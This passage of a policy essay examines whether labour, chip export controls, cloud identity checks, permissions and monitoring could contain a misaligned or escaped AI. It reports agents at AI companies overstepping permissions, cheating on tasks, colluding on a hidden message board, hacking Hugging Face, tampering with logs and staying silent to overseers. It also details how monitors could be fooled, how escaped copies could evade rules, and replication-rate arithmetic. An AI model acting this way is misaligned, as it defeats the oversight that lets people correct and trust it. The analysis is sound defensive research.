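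Suppose the chain needs 10 million people, and 100,000 of them become convinced that an AI is dangerous and walk out. If they are spread evenly, each workplace loses one employee in a hundred, fewer than are off sick on an ordinary day. If they include everyone who runs the grid's control rooms, much of the chain stops. So the number of people who could stop an AI may be far smaller than the number it needs. A large workforce also gives an AI more people to ask if it is looking for one accomplice, whereas a strike needs many people in the right places to agree.

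Small groups far from any computer sometimes have this power. In June 2026, South Korean ready-mixed concrete drivers went on strike and disrupted major semiconductor construction sites, as Chen reported in *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply* (2026). The drivers knew whom they were bargaining with. Their strike could delay future chips, but it would not have affected an AI already running.

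Workers who use their power may also encourage employers to get rid of it. Samsung plans to run chip factories without staff by 2030, after its chip workers won a dispute over bonuses (Saleem, *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage*, 2026). The company may well miss that date, but every strike over pay gives managers another reason to automate, whether or not they think about misaligned AI.

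The need for workers does more to discourage open war. If an AI attacked people, the whole workforce would learn that it was hostile, and many would flee or refuse to help. War would also damage the supply chain, even if nobody was trying to cut off the AI's supplies. Russia's invasion of Ukraine closed plants in Mariupol and Odesa that had supplied much of the neon used in chip-making lasers. Chip makers managed with stockpiles and other suppliers, but a worldwide conflict could cut off dozens of materials at once, along with the ships that carry substitutes.

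AI Impacts' argument against extermination therefore applies to open war too. But an AI could still pursue its aims by corrupting a company's decisions or gradually gaining influence over a government, while miners, electricians and everyone else kept working and supplying it. The AI's need for so many workers protects people much better against extermination and open rebellion than against a quiet takeover.

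### A map that counts people

Cotra would like a detailed map of everything that sustains AI, showing which tasks people do, which tasks machines do, and how many people could disappear without affecting the AIs. GLOBAÏA's map shows where many of the sites are. For Cotra's purpose, researchers would also need to record, for each site:

- how many people it needs on each shift, and how long it could run without them;
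- how long a newcomer would take to learn each job, with and without an AI giving instructions;
- how many weeks of stock its customers hold, and which other sites could replace it;
- how many of its staff would have to leave before it stopped.

Companies could check some of the answers by experiment. A cloud company could keep people out of one data centre for three months and log every fault that software couldn't fix. A chip maker could let one production line run without technicians until it stopped. Researchers could collect similar evidence about mines and ports from strikes, storms and epidemics.

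The researchers should count the people needed to keep a small AI population running for ten years, to sustain today's population, and to let it grow. If the first number were already a few thousand, the protection would be much weaker than if the figure were Cotra's tens of millions. For the other two, the trend would matter most. If the count stayed in the millions while sales of humanoids doubled each year, Lee's view that people will keep the last few per cent of the work would look right. Going from tens of millions to thousands is a drop of about ten-thousandfold, so if the count fell tenfold every two or three years, Cotra's ten years would look realistic, and governments would have some warning.

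The same map would show an attacker, human or AI, which few hundred people to threaten or recruit. The researchers could publish the totals and keep the details of individual sites confidential.

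## Controls on chips, cloud computing and model releases

Few of the people who keep AI running know which AI their work supports, but a government might find out by tracking where chips are and who is using them. With that information, officials could cut off a dangerous AI without persuading miners and grid operators to strike.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sastry and colleagues, is the founding statement of this idea. It argues that governments could use chips to see who is developing advanced AI and to influence which systems get built. Chips are physical objects that officials can count and stop at a border, while it is much harder to stop people from copying data, algorithms or trained models. Governments would also have few companies to deal with. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only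 one that builds the machines that print their finest circuits.

That work was about large-scale AI, which often needs thousands of chips in one data centre, but an escaped AI might need very few chips.

### Thousands of chips to train, a few to run

For each token it produces, a model does roughly two calculations per parameter it uses, a multiplication and an addition. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and an agent running on it produces five million tokens a day, which is Bollinger and colleagues' figure for a very active agent. It then does about

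2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^6 = 10^18 calculations a day.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 calculations. The same amount of computing would run this agent for 100 million days, or about 270,000 years. Agents also have to read documents and their own earlier work, which could multiply the computing they need by ten or more, but even with a tenfold increase, the agent could run for about 27,000 years on that amount.

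The table shows the same comparison in H100 chips. Each chip is assumed to perform 4 × 10^14 calculations a second in a real training run, about 40% of its theoretical speed.

| Task | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| Train a model with 10^26 calculations in three months | about 32,000 |
| Train a model with 10^25 calculations in three months | about 3,200 |
| Run a model near the frontier | 8 to 16, sometimes 72 or more |
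| Run a small model such as Qwen3.6-27B | 1 |

A cluster of 32,000 H100s is hard to hide because it uses about as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes. But an escaped AI could start with a single eight-GPU server, which fits in a cupboard, though it gives off a lot of heat. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that the world had the equivalent of about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025, enough for nearly three million such servers.

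Controls on chips are therefore much more likely to stop an escaped AI from training a successor from scratch than to stop it from running. An AI that stayed with its developer could do both on chips the developer had bought legally.

### Export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export its most advanced AI chips to China and certain other countries. It tightened the rules in 2023 and has since both loosened and tightened them. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire) describes the H200 as the most powerful AI chip the US had ever approved for sale there. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that the decision helped Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term but did not seem to be slowing China's efforts to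 build its own chips. If those efforts succeed, AI chips will have a second supply chain, which American officials can't control.

The rules now depend on who the buyer is as well as where the chips are going. In June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, confirmed that a company headquartered in China needs a licence wherever it operates. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) therefore advises sellers to find out who ultimately owns their customers. A further rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*,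 2026).

Smugglers have evaded these controls on a large scale. Epoch AI estimates that they had taken the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch's researchers guess that about a quarter of it is detected. Publicly alleged cases alone add up to the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s, though courts have not yet ruled on most of them.

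Two alleged cases account for most of that total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which did not have room to store or use them all. In the other case, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. Chips may be easy to count, but people still have to inspect the sites and trace the roughly 50,000 GPUs that the survey did not find.

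At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of boosting profits at the expense of national security and asked why the government had let him (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Whether or not her accusation is fair, a company that earns money on every chip has a weak incentive to look hard for reasons to refuse a sale.

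Export controls make chips scarcer and more expensive for Chinese companies, even if some chips get through. They would do little to stop a misaligned AI, which isn't based in any one country and doesn't need to move chips across a border. Export controls wouldn't apply if it persuaded someone in Ohio to buy eight GPUs and install them in a rented office.

The controls might still help indirectly, by keeping large stocks of chips out of countries whose governments would not help to shut down a rogue AI. But smuggling puts hundreds of thousands of chips in the hands of people who want to avoid questions about them. Epoch AI points out that Chinese law doesn't prohibit reselling these chips within China.

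### Renting chips under a false name

For years, Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips were able to rent them abroad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

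In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify who their foreign customers were and to report customers who used their services to train large AI models. The rule would also have let the department ban some customers (Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024)). The proposal imposed no immediate duties (Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* (2024)). The department took comments until the end of April 2024 but appears never to have issued a final rule.

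Members of Congress were still trying to deal with the problem in June 2026, when Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act. Gottheimer said America's adversaries could get around the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy". But the bill would allow, not require, cloud companies to report suspicious customers, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

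The November 2026 rule goes further by requiring a licence from anyone who supplies advanced chips knowing that a data centre will use them to provide a lot of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) describes the rule's purpose as bringing controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. That is about 760 H100s, each of which scores about 15,800. An operator must count the chips in separate data centres together if it runs them as one system. Data centres already serving such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue.

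This rule could seriously inconvenience a Chinese company that wants to train a large model in Malaysia. An escaped AI could avoid it by claiming to be a small design studio in Portugal. It would also stay far below the threshold, since 760 H100s could run at least 47 copies of a model that needs 16 of them.

A rule aimed at misaligned AI would have to cover every customer, American or foreign, who rented even one powerful server. People can sometimes rent these servers without showing identification, and one of Segerie's readers rented three that way. If every cloud company checked identification, an agent would need a stolen identity, a convincing forgery or a person willing to sign the contract. Some agents would manage that, but each extra step would give someone a chance to notice the agent.

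The check would also have to continue after the account opened. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, points out that identity checks screen customers before a sale but cannot monitor what happens afterwards. An agent that broke into a verified customer's account would avoid them entirely. Avellar also suggests comparing a customer's declared use with public records of its business. A cloud company that did this regularly might question a dental practice that had started renting 64 GPUs. But it would have to do so before the agent moved on, and the same rental would look much less suspicious from a software company's hijacked account.

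### Reporting large training runs

A reporting threshold requires companies to tell the government about any training run above a certain size. President Biden's order set the threshold at 10^26 calculations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the federal requirement. California used the same figure to define frontier models in SB 53, a law it passed that year. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 calculations. It presumes that models above this threshold pose a "systemic risk" and requires their developers to notify the European Commission.

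The US briefly tried to involve cloud companies as well. In its *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025, BIS told them to treat helping certain foreign companies train a powerful model as a warning sign. The rule also created an export control on the weights of such models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the control on weights.

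A legitimate company will usually report its own training run, but a rogue AI won't, so it matters whether the developer or the cloud company has to report. If cloud companies had to report large runs, an escaped AI would have trouble training a frontier model from scratch unnoticed. It could try to divide the work among several providers so that each saw only a small part, but that would slow training and create more customer accounts for someone to investigate.

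The AI might not need to train a model from scratch, though. DeepSeek reportedly spent $10,000 fine-tuning a model. The same amount would rent an H100 for 4,000 hours at $2.50 an hour. That is enough for about 6 × 10^21 calculations, less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold. On that budget, an agent could adapt an open-weight model to its own purposes without coming close to any reporting requirement.

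A report would also reveal little about a misaligned AI that was helping its developer build the next model. The developer would correctly report the number of calculations in the training run, but that number would not depend on the goals the new model was acquiring.

### Chips that report where they are

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to verify that exported AI chips haven't been moved to places where they aren't allowed. For example, trusted servers could send a signal to a chip and time its reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. A chip in Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, so it could not pass for a chip in Singapore unless someone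 had stolen its secret key and was using it to answer from a machine in that city.

Timed signals are less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared them with several other methods, including video inspections and GPS. One of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, explains in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that only timed signals and physical inspections met all their standards for accuracy, security and reliability. In more than ten million simulated scenarios, inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. But Avellar points out that a chip doesn't respond to the signals while it is in a crate or a warehouse.

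The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, publicly called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review). Nvidia did not comment on his account.

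In November 2026 the Chip Security Act was not yet law and was part of negotiations over the annual defence bill. The version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the first requirements, which Rehman (2026) calls too slow in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman also objects that the bill allows inspections to be "periodic" instead of random, which would give smugglers time to move chips. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but nuclear inspectors rely on short notice for the same reason.

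Even perfect tracking would only show officials where a chip was. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or a middleman with ties to China, and its location would be the same in both cases. This objection is even stronger for misaligned AI, because an agent that breaks into a university's server can use its chips without moving them.

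*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, discusses a more powerful control, in which chips would need a digital licence that a regulator or manufacturer renewed periodically. A chip whose licence expired would stop working or slow down. If investigators knew which chips a rogue AI was using, the regulator or manufacturer could refuse to renew their licences without anyone having to find the buildings that housed them.

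However, an agent on a stolen server could use the owner's valid licence until somebody noticed, and might even then have until the next renewal date. Older chips would keep working without licences for years. Licensing would also give whoever controlled it the power to switch off much of the world's AI, and a misaligned AI would have a strong reason to try to steal that power. No US law requires chips that need a licence to run. According to *The Chip Security Act*, a supporters' page from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the bill states that it may not be interpreted as requiring a "kill switch".

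### Once the weights are public

These controls can do little about a model that anyone can download, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Chinese company Moonshot released it in October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. On 3 December it ranked first among open-weight models on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

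As a precaution, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web. The previous version had scored 33%, so the precaution removed only a small part of the increase in hacking ability. People who download the weights can also train the model further on whatever Moonshot left out.

Once the weights were public, Moonshot could no longer cut off an agent that misused the model. With a reporting threshold, a government might have known that the model was coming, but the threshold doesn't help against copies, because nobody has to train the model again. Identity checks at cloud companies can still make it harder to rent a machine to run it on, and export controls can still limit how many chips are available in some countries. All the remaining protection comes from hardware, mostly from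 the cost of large servers.

Smaller models don't even provide that protection. In November 2026 the programmer Willison (2026) wrote about running Qwen 3.8 27B on his laptop. No proposed rule would track laptops, and such a rule would be hard to justify.

A Claude or GPT model that installed Kimi on a stolen server would not be copying itself, so the greater danger is probably a misaligned open-weight model or an agent that someone has deliberately set loose.

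### Stopping a company that cooperates

On 12 June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could stop the use of a model that its developer still controlled. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, launched three days earlier, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company had no easy way to sort its customers by nationality (SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026)), so it disabled both models for every customer (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)).

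The restrictions lasted 18 days. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic in a letter of 30 June that it no longer needed a licence (Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)), and the company began restoring access on 1 July.

Anthropic obeyed the order at once, although its legal basis was doubtful. The government did not publish the order when it took effect, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) had to rely on Anthropic's description. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export law because it applied to people who merely used a model. For years, BIS had held that letting a foreigner use software on an American server was not an export if the person couldn't download it.

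The powers are clearer in Europe. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the research exemption in the EU's AI Act covers such tests.

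A government can stop a cooperating company from offering a model, and in June this took less than a day. When a model reaches people only through its developer's servers, the developer is a choke point because it has a known address, can see the accounts, and risks ruin if it ignores the state.

However, the June order shut out customers, whom a misaligned AI may not need. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees, which implied that its American employees could keep using the models. It might therefore have barely affected an agent working inside the company on the company's own research. To stop such an agent, the government would have had to order Anthropic to switch off its internal copies too, and then find some way to check that it had done so.

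Neither case tested what a government could do about a copy outside the company. If someone had stolen Mythos 5's weights before 12 June, the government would not have sent the thief a letter, and the thief might have ignored one anyway. A European fine would not work against a worm on a thousand hijacked computers either, because there would be no provider to pay it. The authorities would have to find the machines, often in several countries, and persuade or force each owner to disconnect them.

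These controls would also have to work quickly. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face within two days in July, and in December the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI. An investigation five months later may well make companies more careful, but it can't interrupt an attack.

### Power, privacy and research

A government that can cut off any AI can also cut off the AI its critics use, or the competitors of a company it favours. The June order adds to this worry because it came in an unpublished letter and ended with another letter 18 days later. In Forethought's coup scenarios, control over everyone else's chips would also be very useful to a leader with an obedient AI workforce.

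Supporters of controls can answer that the power should come with rules. Anthropic itself said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)). A law could require the government to publish its reasons, let a court review them promptly, and make each order expire unless a second body renewed it. This is a good answer, but the United States had no such law in June.

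Another objection is that controls on chips would become a system of surveillance. Nvidia says it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its products. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that location checks let companies prove where their chips are without the government watching them. That seems right for timed signals, which reveal roughly how far away a chip is but not what it is calculating. The reply is less reassuring about the checks that would help against misaligned AI, since those have to reveal something about what a customer is doing. A cloud company could record only how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but by those measures a rogue agent might look just like a start-up with a busy chatbot.

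Controls would also slow researchers down and raise their costs. A university laboratory with a few servers doesn't have a compliance department, and a doctoral student can't wait three months for a licence. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend exempting small-scale computing. The November rule effectively exempts most laboratories, since few rent 760 H100s to Chinese companies.

The exemption that protects the laboratory also covers an escaped AI, which needs about the same amount of hardware. Lowering the reporting threshold to eight GPUs would send BIS more reports than it could handle. BIS already has a small budget and outdated technology, according to Avellar, and even the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would not fully solve the problem.

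Cloud companies could instead check the identity of everyone who rents a server with eight or more powerful GPUs, and report to the government only when a customer uses thousands. The laboratory would have to show identification once but would not need permission to do its research. An agent could no longer rent such a server just by paying, though it could still get through with a stolen passport or a helpful human, or break into a machine without renting one.

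## Permissions, monitoring and shutdown

A company that runs its own agents can tell who is using its chips without a government's help. It creates the agents' accounts, sets their budgets and can switch them off. It can choose these permissions so that an agent has to depend on people even where the supply chain doesn't require it. However, an agent gets less done when it has to wait for a person.

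### Making an agent come back and ask

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to repair its website overnight. The easiest setup gives the agent the same access as the engineer who started it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), most people who use agents at technology companies do this and let the agent act without asking first. If the shop's agent goes wrong, it can reach everything the engineer can, including the customer database and the payment system.

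The shop could instead make sure that the agent regularly needs something from a person.

| Control | In the shop | Choke-point test it serves | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credential | Opens a test copy of the website and nothing else | No substitute | The agent stops when a repair needs other access |
| Expiring credential | Lapses at 6 a.m. unless an engineer renews it | In time | Long jobs wait for a renewal |
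| Spending limit | $50 a night for servers and AI models | Refusable, in time | Expensive jobs stop halfway |
| Approval by two people | Both must agree before a change reaches customers | Visible, refusable | Minutes if they are awake, hours if not |
| Log the agent can't alter | Records every command on a separate machine | Visible | Almost none for the agent, but people have to read it |

Expiring credentials are useful because people are often not paying attention. An agent with a permanent password keeps its access until somebody notices a problem and acts, whereas an agent whose password lapses every morning loses access unless somebody renews it. But an engineer who gets tired of renewing the password may write a program to do so, and the agent then no longer depends on a person to keep its access.

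A spending limit caps the damage an agent can do, but the agent may look for a substitute. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that had run out of credit. Opus noted that the instructions called for GPT-3.5 but that the scoring program checked only the answers. It then used a free model it found online. The empty account would have stopped an agent that couldn't reach the rest of the internet, so a spending limit works much better alongside narrow access.

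Approval usually takes the most time. If the shop's agent takes 2,000 actions a night and each approval takes five minutes, approving them all would take about 167 hours. If only ten actions could do lasting harm, approving those would take 50 minutes. The shop has to identify the ten in advance, and a second approver adds little protection if both look at the same evidence. It is easy to require approval for copying a model's weights, because few people need to do it and a delay does little harm. In May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to weights. Google DeepMind planned to, and 80,000 Hours knew of no such protection at Meta.

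Logs help only if the agent can't change them. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, METR's David Rein (2026) argues that companies should protect the systems that record agents' actions as critical security equipment, and should distrust anything the agents write. Agents have so far been bad at hiding what they do, and recent incidents left plenty of evidence. Logs also have to last. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), an annual review of break-ins that Google's security company Mandiant investigates, recommends keeping them well beyond the usual 90 days, because some intruders have gone unnoticed for nearly 400 days.

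### Means, motive and opportunity at four companies

Permissions matter most inside AI companies, where agents often run on unreleased models and have large numbers of chips within reach. The broadest evidence comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored agents. METR wanted to know whether the agents could start a *rogue deployment*, in which a group of agents works on its own and no person has approved it or knows about it.

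The agents had the means to start a small unauthorized deployment. They could take roughly as much computing power as the employee they worked for, set up machines to run agents on it, and hide this from casual supervision. At Anthropic, an agent might have obtained enough computing power to run about one copy of a frontier model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when they could easily check their progress.

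They were much worse at strategy and stealth. Rein, who tested Anthropic's monitoring for METR, collected 16 plans for defeating it that would work and 16 that wouldn't, and Anthropic's best internal models could hardly tell them apart. In a different test, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible, and it made nothing in any of its four runs.

METR also found that agents had a motive to misbehave. When given hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. On one programming task, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. An agent running out of computing power might take more for the same reason. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

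To test what opportunity a misaligned Claude would have, Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as one. He could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes. A model's written reasoning is equivalent to those notes, and models at the time needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. Rein thought that the monitoring could easily miss any one harmful action, but that a misaligned Claude would need to take so many that Anthropic would catch it within days, or weeks at most.

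METR concluded that agents at these companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have hidden a sizeable one from an active investigation or kept it running once the company made shutting it down a high priority. At that time, the companies could stop a rogue deployment they knew about, but they might not have noticed a small one.

METR acknowledges the report's limits. A company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Participants could remove or anonymise private details, and METR noted these changes only when it judged the details highly relevant to the risk. To preserve its relationships with the companies, METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons. The companies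 could not veto the public report, an improvement on earlier arrangements. Rein's test covered only one of the four companies.

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. By early December it appeared not to have published a second industry-wide report, though it had reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessments. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it redacted nothing.

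METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Meanwhile, an accident at OpenAI had provided the closest thing to a second test of rogue deployment.

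### The message board at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face began with an ordinary permission. OpenAI's technical report explains that agents in many training and testing runs shared one credential for an internal service that supplied software packages. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note on the service asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. The agents didn't need to hack the service to do this, because the credential already let them write to it.

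OpenAI had several chances to intervene.

| Date in 2026 | Warning sign | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The agents carried on |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity | On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The service failed under the agents' traffic | OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed testing on 7 July |
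| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems | It investigated, told Hugging Face and began containment on 20 July |

The agents got back onto the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI began containment twelve days after the escape and a week after the break-in ended. Hugging Face noticed first and disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

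When OpenAI dealt with the outage in early July, it wiped the message board without knowing the board existed. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that the agents had another within two days. They still had a reason to look for a new channel because OpenAI had given them the same kind of task. The leaders responsible for security incidents did not yet realise how much the agents were communicating.

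Three outside investigators later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). thezvi recounts in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the second board and some 700 joined the attack. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Holden Karnofsky's scenario assumes that AIs working against people would never inform on each other, and the agents' silence is some evidence for that assumption. But the agents ran on only two models and many had similar tasks, so a more varied group might behave differently.

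Some agents also tried to tamper with logs, according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that others broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in the company's security monitoring. These incidents are a reason to take Rein's advice about protecting the monitoring equipment seriously.

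These events mostly fit METR's conclusion. OpenAI had started the agents, so they weren't strictly a rogue deployment, but they cooperated for days without its knowledge. Once OpenAI investigated seriously, it began to contain them within a day. That is only weak evidence that OpenAI could have beaten a determined group of agents, because the attack had mostly stopped by then.

OpenAI says the safeguards on its released products would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe. It had left them off during the tests to measure the models' full abilities, which made sense only if the test environment was secure. It now plans to monitor agents' reasoning more widely and centralise its response to incidents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security alone will prevent similar escapes as agents become more capable.

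### Noticing in minutes, stopping in hours

OpenAI noticed another case much faster. An agent contacted an outside chatbot, and the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run, which was almost 90% of the total delay.

An automatic pause could remove much of this delay. *OpenAI pauses advanced AI model after repeated security evasions* describes a system that OpenAI added after suspending access to another model. Because each step may look harmless on its own, the system examines an agent's whole sequence of actions and pauses the agent for human review if the sequence looks suspicious. The main drawback would be false alarms. If a company had 10,000 runs a day and the system wrongly paused one in fifty for an hour's review, the reviews would take 200 hours a day, which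 is the work of 25 people on eight-hour shifts.

If an agent has already broken into someone else's system, stopping the agent doesn't complete the response. The company running the agent can withdraw its permissions but can't secure the victim's servers. Hugging Face had already discovered the intrusion into its systems when OpenAI got in touch, but another victim might not have. A victim that doesn't know about a break-in can't replace its credentials or check what else the agent did.

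An agent could also weaken the monitoring while following a routine instruction. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up a slow server, and it switches off the program that records its commands because that program uses processing power. If the agent's credentials didn't allow it to change the monitoring, the attempt would fail with an error message.

### When copies start faster than people remove them

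These controls work while the agent runs on machines its owner can switch off. If copies are running on other people's machines, stopping one leaves the rest. Qu and colleagues give the condition for such a group to persist as

λ_spawn > λ_takedown,

where λ_spawn is the rate at which new working copies start and λ_takedown is the rate at which people remove them.

Following a single copy shows what this requires. Suppose a copy runs for L days on average before someone removes it. It needs S days to find and break into a suitable machine, and C days to install a new copy there. During its life it starts about

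R = L / (S + C)

new copies. If R is above 1, the group grows. If R is below 1, it eventually dies out.

C was very short in Palisade's experiments, where Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Detection is far slower. Kutscher reports that intruders in Mandiant's 2025 cases went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before, and that the victim was the first to find evidence in only 52% of cases. For espionage, the median was 122 days. The table uses 14 days for L.

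| Time to find and enter a suitable machine | New copies per copy, if installing takes 60 minutes | If installing takes 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 336 | 672 |
| 1 day | 13.4 | 13.7 |
| 7 days | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 days | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Installing twice as fast doubles growth only if the next machine is already available. If finding one takes a week, saving half an hour on installation makes almost no difference, and if it takes 20 days, the group dies out at either speed. Air and colleagues supplied the targets, so they did not measure S, but they expect the shortage of reachable, badly protected GPU servers to be the main obstacle.

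Fourteen days is only a rough guide to how long a copy would last, because the figure comes from human intruders, some of whom try hard to avoid detection. A copy of Palisade's largest model has to transfer about 119 gigabytes and then keep expensive GPUs busy, which the owner might notice sooner. But companies that work with AI routinely do both, and an owner who detects a copy still has to remove it.

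The search time would change too. It would rise as the group used up the easiest machines, and once defenders had caught one copy, they could warn others about the flaw it had used, making the remaining machines harder to enter. An agent that could find new flaws would partly avoid this. S would fall if capable models became small enough to run on ordinary computers, which far outnumber GPU servers.

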